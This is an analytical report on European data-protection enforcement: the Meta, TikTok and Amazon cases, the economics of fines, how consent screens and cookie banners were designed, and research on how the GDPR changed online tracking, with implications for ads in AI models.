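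TikTok lost on the main legal question in June 2026, when Ireland's High Court upheld the findings against it over data transfers to China and the regulator's right to fine it. The court left the amount of the fine for a separate judgment, but set aside the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) gives the reasons: the regulator had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's new safeguards made no difference to the remedy. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime.

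### What a fine costs in advance

A company that is deciding whether to risk a fine can estimate its cost like this:

Expected penalty = chance of a fine × amount × share that survives appeal × discount for delay

The discount applies because money paid later costs less today. If money earns a yearly return *r* and the company pays after *t* years, the discount is 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. The company then compares the expected penalty with the total it gains from the practice until someone stops it.

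Suppose an assistant's operator earns an extra €200 million a year in Europe by using users' old chats, as well as the current one, to choose ads. An order stops the practice after five years, slightly longer than the 55 months the Meta case took. The operator faces a 50% chance of a €400 million fine, about the size of Meta's, and expects 60% of it to survive appeal. The appeal takes another four years, so the operator would pay after nine, and its money earns 8% a year.

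The 60% is a guess. None of Amazon's Luxembourg fine currently stands, while France's highest administrative court cut another Amazon fine, over monitoring warehouse workers, from €32 million to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

With these figures, the discount is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 0.5 × €400 million × 0.6 × 0.5, or €60 million. That is less than four months of gains. Five years of gains, discounted at the same rate, are worth about €799 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

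| Assumption changed | Expected penalty (€ million) | Gain from the practice (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 799 |
| The fine is certain | 120 | 799 |
| The whole fine survives appeal | 100 | 799 |
| The company pays at once, in year five | 82 | 799 |
| The fine is €2 billion | 300 | 799 |
| An order stops the practice after two years | 60 | 357 |

How long the practice lasts matters most. Stopping it three years earlier removes €442 million of gain, more than the €400 million fine would cost even if it were certain, immediate and immune to appeal. Of the factors in the penalty, the amount of the fine can increase most, because the chance of a fine and the share that survives appeal cannot exceed 100%. But the fine would have to be about €5.3 billion to match the gain. The GDPR limits fines for large companies to 4% of annual turnover, so only a company with a turnover above €133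 billion could receive one that big.

These results depend heavily on the company's gain, which outsiders rarely know. If the gain were €15 million a year, the same expected penalty would slightly exceed it. The chance of a fine is also uncertain. Only 1.3% of all GDPR cases end in a fine, and using that rate would reduce the expected penalty to €1.6 million, but it is far too low for a well-prepared complaint against a large company. The formula also leaves out legal fees, compensation claims and bad publicity. A fine can affect a company's accounts well before the company pays it. Meta has already made provision for unpaid fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026).

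### Evidence that fines deter anyway

In a noyb survey of people who work in data protection, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would move its decision-makers toward more compliance, and 61.5% said fines on other organizations would influence their company too. The second result matters more because most companies are never fined. If it is right, one large fine could improve the conduct of thousands of companies, a benefit that the calculation for a single company leaves out.

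But the survey measures opinions about behavior. It doesn't show how much more a company would comply, or whether the company would give up a profitable practice or merely rewrite its privacy notice. Privacy officers also have some reason to overestimate the effect, since management's fear of fines helps justify their budgets.

Observed behavior would be better evidence. A researcher could count the trackers on competitors' websites before and after a regulator fines one company, and compare the change with the change on similar sites in a country without such a fine. Individual cases are weaker evidence, and they are mixed. France fined Google €50 million in 2019 over forced consent, but this evidently did not settle Google's problems with consent. In September 2025 France fined Google €325 million, and according to noyb, the order also required valid consent for advertising cookies when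 people create a Google account.

Most of Meta's many Irish fines cannot show that the company ignored earlier ones. The case numbers that the register gives for Meta and WhatsApp date from 2018 to April 2021, before either company received its first Irish fine.

Fines may well work better on ordinary companies than on the largest platforms. A retailer with a careless cookie banner gains little from it and may not be able to afford years of litigation, so even a modest fine could outweigh the benefit. The survey and the calculation would then be consistent, but this gives little reason to expect fines to work on the few companies that dominate the market for AI assistants.

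### Whether orders or fines changed conduct

Amazon and Meta changed their legal basis before paying their advertising fines. Amazon moved to consent. Meta stopped relying on contract after the 2022 decision, but the EDPB also rejected the basis it moved to first. The prospect of paying the fines may have contributed to these changes, but the orders and the court rulings behind them are the more likely cause, because they put future advertising revenue at risk. However, if an order is suspended, the practice can continue even after the company loses in court, as TikTok's case shows.

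Amazon may also have found it unusually easy to comply. It earns most of its money from selling goods and cloud services, and shoppers tell it what they want when they search, so it can show them relevant ads without a profile. Users also tell an assistant what they need, but its operator may depend much more on advertising. Amazon could also comply by asking for consent and keep advertising to everyone who agreed, and the CNPD could check the new arrangement. An order against manipulative answers would be harder to follow and to check, because the company would have to change how its model responds to people and the regulator would have to judge the result across millions of private conversations.

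## Consent: how companies changed the legal ground and the screen

Amazon changed the legal basis for its European advertising to consent in one step. Meta first tried two other legal bases that gave users no real choice, and has since used three versions of a consent screen.

| Period | What users saw | Data behind the ads | What ended the stage | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to April 2023 | New terms to accept, or no service | Full profile | EDPB ruling against contract, December 2022 | 58 |
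| April to November 2023 | No new question, but a right to object | Full profile | CJEU judgment of July 2023 and EDPB ban of October 2023 | 7 |
| November 2023 to November 2024 | A choice between personalized ads and a paid subscription | Full profile, unless the user paid | European Commission's preliminary findings, July 2024 | 12 |
| November 2024 to January 2026 | The same choice, with "less personalized ads" offered at a later step | Full profile, or mainly the current session | Threat of daily penalties after the decision of April 2025 | 14 |
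| Since January 2026 | The same choice, then a compulsory choice between the two kinds of ads | Full profile, or mainly the current session | Still in use | About 11 so far |

### Contract and legitimate interests

Ireland's orders of December 2022 gave Meta three months to bring its advertising on Facebook and Instagram into line with the GDPR. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Enforcement Notice* (2023), Meta's response could include finding another legal basis and meeting its conditions. On the deadline, 5 April 2023, Meta changed the legal basis for most of its behavioral advertising from contract to legitimate interests. Users could object, but the apps did not ask for their consent, and Meta kept using much the same data.

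Ireland's regulator asked the other regulators for their views before giving its own. Hamburg's regulator replied that consent was the only legal basis left. The Dutch regulator thought Meta's interests were not legitimate, the data use was not necessary, and users' rights outweighed Meta's interests anyway. Meta had kept contract as its legal basis for using some data that it called non-behavioral. The EDPB later found that Meta was using contract to justify ads based on people's location and their interactions with earlier ads, which the EDPB considered behavioral.

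In July 2023, the CJEU ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalize advertising without consent. Ireland's regulator served the EDPB's ban on Meta on 10 November, to take effect a week later. The ban covered behavioral advertising based on contract or legitimate interests, so Meta could continue the same advertising if it obtained valid consent.

### Pay-or-consent

In November 2023 Meta began asking users for consent to personalized ads. Those who refused had to pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads, an arrangement known as pay-or-consent.

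Meta's main legal support was a phrase in the CJEU's judgment, which said that companies must offer an equivalent service to people who refuse consent, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court also held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance matters when judging whether the consent is free. Meta (2026) reads the judgment as endorsing subscriptions in principle. Duball, in *EU DPAs seek proper clampdown on adtech industry*, notes more cautiously that the court did not explicitly rule out a paid alternative. The cautious reading is better because the court never assessed Meta's subscription or said when a fee is necessary.

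Regulators raised practical objections almost immediately. Hielke Hijmans of Belgium's regulator pointed out that a teenager might have to pay €156 for a year's access, and asked what would happen to data Meta had already collected. Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, asked what Meta could still do with the data of people who paid.

In an opinion of 17 April 2024, the EDPB concluded that large platforms will in most cases be unable to obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. The EDPB said they should consider also offering a free option that uses less personal data or none, such as one with contextual advertising. Seven months later Meta introduced an option fairly close to the one described, although the opinion hadn't ordered it to.

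In October 2024 the CJEU set other limits on the use of personal data for ads in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21). Max Schrems of noyb had received ads aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event but had not put it on his Facebook profile. The court held that the public mention did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for personalized ads. It also held that a company may not use all the personal data it has gathered to target ads with no time limit and no distinction between types of data.

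The second holding follows from data minimization, the GDPR principle that a company should use only the data it needs for its purpose. It applies even when the user has consented. The court set no maximum period, so companies and regulators can still argue about whether 30 days or three years is acceptable. But under this holding, a company that runs an assistant can't safely rely on consent to advertising alone to use every chat a person has ever had.

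### The Digital Markets Act decision

When the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to get consent before combining people's data, the gatekeeper must also offer a less personalized but equivalent service to people who refuse. The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in March 2024, soon after these duties began to apply. In July it reached the preliminary view that Meta's subscription model broke both requirements. Meta replied that the subscription followed "the direction of the highest court in Europe" (Fortune, 2024).

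Meta nevertheless added a free option in November 2024, which it calls "less personalized ads". This option uses what the person sees in the current session, going back no more than two hours, along with their age, location, gender and engagement with ads, but not the rest of their Facebook and Instagram history (Fortune, 2024). In exchange, people see some ads that they cannot skip for a few seconds, according to ABC News. Meta also cut the subscription price by 40% (MLex, *Meta to offer users 'less personalized' targeted ads*, 2024).

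The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that the decision covered only March to November 2024, when users had no free alternative to full personalization. The Commission was still examining Meta's newer option. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, accused the Commission of trying to hinder successful American companies, and Meta has appealed.

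The decision took 13 months from the start of the investigation, compared with 55 months for the Irish case over contract. The Commission didn't have to negotiate with a lead authority, and the CJEU had already clarified much of the law on consent. Even so, Meta had replaced the screen it covered five months before the decision.

The prospect of further penalties probably mattered more than the fine. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover until it complies. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $668 million a day, 5% of which is $33 million. The legal maximum would be somewhat lower because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year, but a week or two of payments at that maximum would still equal the €200 million fine.

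Meta's account supports this explanation. Meta says it negotiated over the 2024 option "to avoid significant fines", and that the Commission later "compelled" it to change how it presented that option. PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice* notes that the Commission still wanted more changes in July 2025. Meta agreed to them that December.

### The screen since January 2026

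Users still first choose between a subscription and a version with ads. Those who choose ads and agree to the use of their data then reach a screen where they must pick personalized or less personalized ads. In its report, Meta calls the second choice a "dimmer switch" for the relevance of ads. Meta planned to make these screens impossible to dismiss from March 2026.

The subscription costs €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the phone apps, plus a charge for each additional account. Someone who subscribes in the apps with one Facebook and one Instagram account pays €12.99 a month, or €156 a year, the sum that Hijmans had thought steep for a teenager.

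BEUC, the federation of Europe's national consumer groups, tested the screens in January and concluded in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that most problems remained. The paper credits Meta with removing a particularly misleading step. In the 2024 version, people who chose ads saw a message that they were "all set" before they reached the less personalized option. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority stopped there, which is plausible, though BEUC doesn't have the numbers to prove it.

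BEUC's best remaining objection is that someone who dislikes tracking can buy a subscription on the first screen without learning that a free option with less tracking exists. The screens also present the important choice as paying or seeing ads, when for most people it is probably how much data Meta uses.

BEUC found that the new screen starts from each person's previous setting, and the old version defaulted to personalized ads. Anyone who stopped at "all set" in 2024 would therefore probably find personalized ads already selected in 2026. They must now go through the screen, but they can continue by confirming that default without ever having chosen it.

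BEUC also objects to the ad breaks. The Digital Markets Act allows the alternative service to be worse only where this results directly from having less data, and BEUC argues that a lack of data doesn't require interruptions. Meta might reply that it needs the breaks because less relevant ads earn less money, but lost revenue is hard to fit into the exception. BEUC adds that Meta's screen presents personalized ads mostly in terms of their benefits and the alternative in terms of its drawbacks, such as ads "less related to your interests".

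Meta maintains that it offers a neutral choice and goes well beyond what the law requires. The European Commission has responded more favorably than BEUC. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), it described the planned screens as giving users an "effective choice", the first of its kind on Meta's social networks. The less personalized option had already existed for a year, so the Commission evidently did not count the 2024 version as such a choice. A spokesperson called the change "very positive news", according to Heise's *DMA*.

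Other critics think the less personalized option is itself unlawful without consent. In their *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argue that this option still uses personal data, including what people view and which ads they engage with. They want Meta to offer a subscription, personalized ads and non-personalized ads side by side on the first screen, and to face daily penalties until it does. They also point out that a single session on a social network can reveal a lot about someone, especially when AI analyzes it. This applies even more to an assistant, because one conversation about insomnia may reveal more than two hours of scrolling would.

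### Uptake and the word "free"

The best test of the new screens would be how many people choose each option. The Commission said it would seek evidence on uptake, but by early December 2026 neither it nor Meta appeared to have published any figures. The Commission had also not announced a further decision on the screens. Its most recent action against Meta concerns scam ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

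Meta's statements to investors are weak evidence that few people chose less personalized ads. In October 2025 Meta (2025) warned that further changes to the less personalized option could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as that quarter. Three months later Meta (2026) reported that it had "aligned with the European Commission" on the changes. By July 2026 Meta no longer mentioned the option in its outlook, and its advertising revenue had risen 27% in a year. But that figure is worldwide, and growth elsewhere could easily hide a loss in Europe.

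A separate case may force Meta to reword its first screen, which offers the service "free of charge with ads". A German consumer federation sued over a statement on Facebook's registration page in 2015 that the service "is and remains free". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarizes the 19 November 2026 opinion of Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the court. She proposed that the court treat personal data and consent to their commercial use as a form of payment. If the judges agree, companies will not be allowed to call a service free when users must provide data for commercial use. Nobody would have to prove that the word misled the average consumer, because EU law prohibits this practice in all circumstances.

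The opinion is not binding, and the judgment will come later. The opinion also covers only how companies describe a service, so they could still offer services in exchange for data. A company whose assistant shows contextual ads to people who refuse personalization could more easily justify using the word than one that requires them to accept it. But if contextual ads also make commercial use of personal data from the chat, the company might have to avoid the word there too.

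### Cookie banners

Meta is one company with unusually good lawyers, while cookie banners show what happened when the same rule applied to millions of websites, most of which have no privacy lawyers.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used the five leading suppliers of consent banners. They checked whether each banner asked for an explicit choice, made refusing as easy as accepting, and had no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions, and about half had no "reject all" button.

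The same researchers tested how banner design affects choices by giving 40 people a browser extension that showed different banners as they used the web. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed options there reduced it by 8 to 20 points. The sample is small, but the participants were browsing normally, and the effect of removing the reject button is large enough to take seriously.

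In a larger experiment for France's regulator, the CNIL, Nataliia Bielova and colleagues (2024) tested six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people (*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*). A banner that highlighted refusal led substantially more people to refuse. The first design people saw also influenced their later choices on neutral banners. This strengthens BEUC's complaint about Meta's defaults, since an improved screen may not undo the effect of earlier ones.

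A fair consent screen doesn't protect visitors if the site ignores their choice. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues built software that operated the cookie banners on 97,000 sites popular in the EU and compared the choices it made with the cookies that followed. Among sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data after the software had refused, though the software had to infer what each cookie was for. A regulator who checked only the buttons would miss many of these cases.

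*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens et al., 2025) also found low compliance. It covered about 254,000 pages in 31 countries and found consent screens on 67% of sites, but only 15% met minimal requirements, mostly because the rest had no reject option. The 2020 and 2025 studies used different samples, so the two percentages do not show a trend, but they make it hard to believe that the law had solved the problem seven years after the GDPR took effect.

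### What campaigns against bad banners achieved

In October 2020 the CNIL told websites that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them, and gave them until the end of March 2021 to comply. It then issued formal notices. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Both companies had three months to fix this or pay €100,000 for each day of delay.

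Google began adding a "reject all" button in April 2022, first in France and then elsewhere in Europe. The CNIL could act this quickly because cookies fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which does not send cross-border cases to a lead authority. The order was unusually easy to check, since anyone could count the clicks needed to refuse cookies.

The CNIL's scans of popular French sites also found less tracking. The share of sites that set more than six third-party cookies fell from about a quarter in early 2021 to about an eighth in summer 2024. Advertisers were preparing for browsers without third-party cookies during those years, so the campaign is not the only possible explanation.

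noyb tried a campaign without any official powers. In May 2021 it sent more than 500 draft complaints to companies with banners that it considered unlawful, along with instructions for fixing them. At the start, 81% of the banners had no reject option on the first page, and 73% used misleading colors or contrasts. Companies fixed 42% of the violations within a month, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left. noyb then filed 422 formal complaints.

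That is a good result for a letter. Fixing a banner could be as simple as changing a setting in the supplier's software, and the letter told companies which one. But the companies that complied may have been those with the least to lose by it. noyb's figures also have no comparison group, so some of the fixes might have happened without the letter.

Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that regulators' guidance and fines had affected compliance rates across countries. The supplier of the banner explained 18% of the variation. These findings are consistent with the Google case, because an order can change one company's page without changing thousands of others. They suggest that regulators could achieve more by pursuing the few firms that supply the banners. AI assistants are already concentrated in this way, so an order that changes ChatGPT's consent screen would reach its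 users across Europe at once.

Meta's case and the banners follow the same pattern because a rule that requires valid consent allows a practice to continue as long as enough people agree. This gives the company a reason to adjust whatever affects the answer, such as the price of refusing, the order of the screens, the wording and the default. Each new design raises a slightly different legal question, and the company can keep collecting data while regulators answer it. Meta's first compulsory choice with a free, less personalized option came more than seven and a half years after the 2018 complaints. A signal from the browser or phone could remove the company's control over the design, but only if the law required companies to obey it.

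### Consent to ads based on chat history

A fair screen would let the sleepless user decide separately whether the assistant may remember earlier chats to give better answers and whether the company may use those chats to choose ads. "Yes" and "no" would be equally prominent, with neither selected in advance, and refusing the use of her chats for ads would leave the rest of the service unchanged. She would see how far back the company looks, since *Schrems* rules out unlimited use. The company would need separate, explicit consent to use health information for advertising. She could change her answers later on the same screen, as easily as she gave them.

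The company could also let people choose their own advertising interests. A user might ask for mattress offers for a month without letting the company search her chats for other needs. BEUC quotes the EDPB as saying that excessive tracking is harder to reconcile with data minimization than a system in which users "actively and consciously determine their own preferences".

Unlike a cookie banner, an assistant could ask for consent during a conversation, in words adapted to the person, perhaps just after helping them. The request would then be personalized persuasion too. A regulator can take a screenshot of a banner and count the clicks, but could not easily review millions of differently worded requests. Requiring companies to ask on a fixed screen, outside the chat, would make the rule much easier to enforce.

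When an assistant has memory, users can lose more by refusing to let their chats be used for advertising, because the same record is useful to both them and the company. Someone who rejects advertising cookies usually loses nothing they wanted. But if the only way to keep old chats out of advertising is to switch off memory, a user who works nights must explain her schedule again every time she asks about sleep.

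Suppose 60 of 100 users would refuse personalized ads if they could still use all of the assistant's features. If 45 of those 60 value the assistant's memory more than they dislike the ads, offering memory only to users who accept the ads raises consent from 40% to 85% without changing anyone's opinion of the ads.

In this way, Meta has already disadvantaged some users who refuse. According to its compliance report, people who refuse to let Facebook Dating use their Facebook data cannot use the dating service. Meta says it needs the data to keep its promise that users will not see their Facebook friends there. People who separate Messenger from Facebook have to open a new account, without their old conversations. After discussions with the Commission, Meta added a tool that copies their contacts to the new account, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

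An assistant's operator could avoid most of it by keeping memory on but blocking the advertising system from reading that memory. The CJEU's 2023 judgment on refusing unnecessary uses of data strongly supports this approach.

Even with this separation, information from the user's history could reach the advertising system. Suppose she asks which mattress to buy, and the assistant, remembering her shifts, replies that a night worker may want one that stays cool during the day. If the advertising system reads that reply, it can choose an ad for night workers without opening her history. The operator could call the ad contextual because it depended only on the current chat. To make her refusal effective, the operator would also have to keep the advertising system from using anything in the conversation that came from memory.

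## What the GDPR measurably did to online tracking

A better consent screen is of little use if advertisers still receive just as much data. Outsiders can check this flow of data on the web, because a browser that opens a page also contacts every company whose code the page contains. Researchers have recorded these contacts on thousands of sites to count trackers, which are pieces of software that collect data about visitors, usually for a company other than the site's owner. It is harder to estimate how many trackers the sites would have had without the GDPR.

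### Difference-in-differences

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group subject to a law with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose that the average European site had 10 trackers before the GDPR and 12 after it, while the average American site went from 8 to 13. European sites gained 2 and American sites gained 5, so the estimated effect is 3 fewer trackers per European site than there would have been without the law, even though tracking in Europe rose.

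The main assumption is that both groups would have gained the same number of trackers without the law. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups' tracker counts moved together beforehand. The method also assumes that the law didn't affect the comparison group. If the law reduced tracking there too, the estimate understates its effect. For example, if the GDPR led each American site to drop one tracker, perhaps because those sites had some European visitors, American sites would otherwise have reached 14, and the true effect in Europe would be 4 fewer trackers, not 3.

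Such spillover did occur. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites for audiences outside the EU reduced their connections to technology providers. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) cites related figures from the Batikas team showing that tracker use fell by 7.9% on EU sites and by 12.5% on non-EU sites. Because the GDPR also affected non-EU sites, a difference-in-differences calculation that used them as the control group would wrongly suggest that the law increased tracking in Europe.

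### Trackers per site

In their own study, Miller and colleagues followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019, classing 67 as European based on web address or main audience. Tracking still grew on the European sites after the GDPR, from an average of 16.6 trackers to 22.8, but it grew more on the other sites, from 9.3 to 19.4. Without the law, the European sites would have had an estimated 26.7 trackers on average, about four more than they did, so the GDPR reduced tracking by 14.8% compared with that estimate.

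That percentage assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of trackers without the law, even though the European sites started with almost twice as many. If both had grown by the same percentage, the European sites would have reached about 35 trackers, and the reduction would be 34%. The paper's check using logarithms, which compares proportional growth, implies about 39%. But in a much larger set of 29,735 sites, the effect shrank to about one tracker per site. The evidence that the law reduced tracking is fairly good, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

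The effect also varied by type of tracker. The average European site had 2.2 fewer trackers that collect and share personal data than it would have had without the law, and 0.9 fewer analytics trackers, which measure how people use a site. Advertising trackers did not fall significantly, and neither did the total on news sites, which use the most trackers. The average site also lost about one essential tracker, such as a service that delivers images or video, although the law was not aimed at those.

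Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2022) covers a shorter period but many more sites. Their software opened the homepages of 27,303 sites up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made it appear to be in France. They counted vendors, the outside companies that supply a site with advertising, hosting, analytics and other services. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4 vendors per site, but it returned to its old level by the end of the year. The number of advertising vendors fell the most, by 24%, and in December was still 6% below its starting point.

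Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, because they concluded that the GDPR had also affected non-EU sites and visitors. The sudden drop is still convincing evidence of the law's effect, since it's hard to think of anything else that would make thousands of sites remove vendors in the same week. The rebound is harder to interpret. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR. At that rate, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December without the law, so the GDPR may have caused a lasting reduction of about 0.4 vendors per site, or 3%, even though vendor use appeared to recover fully. Sites restored only a third of the connections they had cut. Most of the rebound came from sites connecting to existing vendors they had not used before.

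According to Miller and colleagues, Vincent Lefrere's team found that cookie-based tracking fell by 27.4% among EU publishers, then rebounded after the first months. The team found no significant effect on the publishers' content or on how much people used it, compared with American publishers. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2024), a survey of the research, also calls the reduction in vendors "short-lived".

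*Clash of the Trackers* (Solomos, Ilia and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this. It tested the same 5,100 popular sites repeatedly from a European university and found that the typical number of trackers fell by almost half between January 2018 and April 2019. The study had no comparison group, but that can't explain why its count fell while Miller and colleagues' count rose. The counts probably differ because each of the study's counts covered a single visit to a homepage. Miller and colleagues used records from many real people, which include any tracker that any of them met on the site that month, presumably including those that load only after someone accepts cookies. A site can therefore load fewer trackers per visit while using more in total.

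### People and data flows

The number of trackers is also a poor measure of how much data each one receives or passes on. *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) examined cookie syncing, in which two companies match their separate identifiers for the same browser so they can combine their records. It found that direct syncing connections between companies fell by about half around the time the GDPR took effect, a much larger drop than in the number of vendors. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found less change in phone apps, with about as many tracking companies in the average app on the UK Google Play Store after the law as before.

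Even when a tracker stays on a site, it can't follow visitors who refuse it. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that places ads on travel booking sites and recognizes visitors by their cookies. It compares major European countries with countries outside the GDPR from April to July 2018. The number of cookies the company observed in Europe fell by 12.5%, but the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the company was more likely to see the same identifier again.

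The most plausible explanation is that many of those who disappeared had already been deleting or blocking cookies, so the company had been recording each of their visits as a new person. Suppose five people click on an ad and three of them buy, but one buyer blocks cookies, so the advertiser cannot connect that purchase to the click. The advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If that buyer opts out and never sees the ad, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, and will pay more for each click. One person's refusal can therefore make everyone else easier to track and more valuable to advertisers. Advertisers did raise their bids, and the company's overall loss of revenue was not statistically significant.

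The most recent large comparison suggests that a visitor's location still makes a big difference to tracking. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections when opened from Germany and Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. Tracking was highest in Australia and the United States (tested from California), which both generally let sites track people until those people object. Only 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, so most sites evidently do not show everyone the European version.

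The 50.5% gap reflects both the GDPR and the older ePrivacy rules on cookies, and a single snapshot can't show how large the gap was before 2018. The figure also describes people who have not accepted cookies. On a sample of 36 of the sites, leaving the cookie banner alone reduced trackers in Germany by 48.5%, so someone who always clicks "accept" probably gets much less protection.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Period | Result |
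|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | All trackers that users met on a site in a month | Non-EU sites | May 2017 to December 2019 | 14.8% fewer than expected |
| Johnson and colleagues | Vendors on a homepage, without consent | The same sites just before the GDPR | May to December 2018 | 15% fewer after a week, none after six months |
| Solomos and colleagues | Trackers on a homepage | The same sites earlier | September 2017 to April 2019 | Almost half gone |
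| Aridor and colleagues | Cookies seen by one company | Countries without the GDPR | April to July 2018 | 12.5% fewer |
| Yu and colleagues | Tracker connections, without consent | The same sites opened from non-EU countries | One snapshot, published in 2026 | 50.5% fewer |

The largest reductions in tracking come from studies that used software to visit sites without agreeing to tracking, or from comparisons that attribute every difference to the law. A lasting reduction of 10% to 20% seems a reasonable guess for the average European, who accepts cookies on some sites and refuses them on others.

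### The law and its enforcement

Most of these studies measure what happened when the GDPR took effect rather than when regulators enforced it. According to Johnson and colleagues, regulators issued no fines over websites' use of these vendors until the end of 2020, so in May 2018 sites were responding to the possibility of a fine. The rebound may show that they stopped worrying about it.

Sites with a small share of European visitors removed about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share, which supports this explanation. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a site with few European visitors could be fined just as much while earning little from tracking them.

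Few studies isolate the effect of enforcement. Johnson and colleagues measured strictness with a 2008 survey in which companies rated their national regulator. Companies in Germany and Sweden rated theirs the strictest, and those in Bulgaria and Greece the least strict. Sites with stricter regulators cut fewer vendors at first but also added fewer back. The differences were modest, and strictness alone had no statistically significant effect after the researchers controlled for other features of the sites. This is a weak test because the survey was ten years old when the GDPR took effect.

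The same researchers also found that vendor use fell when the advertising industry introduced a revised consent standard in autumn 2020, and again around the French regulator's cookie deadline in spring 2021. The French deadline is the closest thing in this research to a test of enforcement. A deadline that companies take seriously seems to change their behavior, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that fining one company reduces tracking by others, and little evidence that fines have improved cookie banners in general.

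Yu and colleagues compare ten countries but rate enforcement as high only in Germany and Spain. Those are also the only EU countries in the sample, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of strong enforcement from the effect of EU law.

### Concentration among vendors

Most sites that removed vendors kept the largest ones. Johnson and colleagues found that when a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

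Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the index rose by 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Google and Facebook caused the increase, since the index for the remaining vendors fell by 6%. Both companies lost customers. The proportion of sites that used Facebook's tools, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. But the two companies' share of the market grew because other vendors lost a larger proportion of their customers.

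It is less clear whether the increase in concentration lasted. By the end of 2018 the overall index was back to normal, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before. Miller and colleagues, who followed sites for a year longer, found no increase in concentration. In their data, trackers from the largest providers fell by 2.4 per site, while those from small providers did not fall significantly. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. A site that removes one of several Google tools has one fewer tracker but is still connected to Google. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the 17% increase as a sign that smaller companies are increasingly at a disadvantage, but that conclusion is too strong because most of the increase disappeared within seven months.

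The 2018 increase in concentration seems to have come from websites choosing large vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered a better product or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. Economists had predicted that consent would favor large companies because people would be more willing to say yes to a familiar name. But sites rarely showed visitors a list of vendors, and concentration rose almost as much on sites without a consent tool (17%) as on sites with one (20%).

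### The advantage of holding your own data

A company that collects data directly from its own users is in an even stronger position than a large vendor. A website that shares data with vendors needs a legal basis for doing so and has to tell visitors who receives the data, so each extra vendor adds work and legal risk. A company that collects the data, builds the profile and selects the ad itself can avoid most of this. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the GDPR puts heavier burdens on third parties' use of data, while treating many uses by the company in charge of the data as legitimate.

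In *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024) used data on 42 million ads on 111 publishers' sites in 2016 to estimate that European ad prices fall by 18% when advertisers cannot track the user. In a second study, of apps in 2023, the drop was 23%. Google and Facebook rely more than independent publishers do on data from their own services, which policymakers have tended to regard as less intrusive. A rule against sharing data can therefore reduce a newspaper's advertising income while leaving its largest competitors with most of their data.

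The GDPR still applies to companies that use data they collect themselves. The CJEU's 2023 judgment against Meta covered data from Meta's own services as well as from other sites. But a regulator has to win such a case against each company, and Meta's took years. Tracking fell quickly in 2018 because thousands of website owners could each delete some code without changing their main product.

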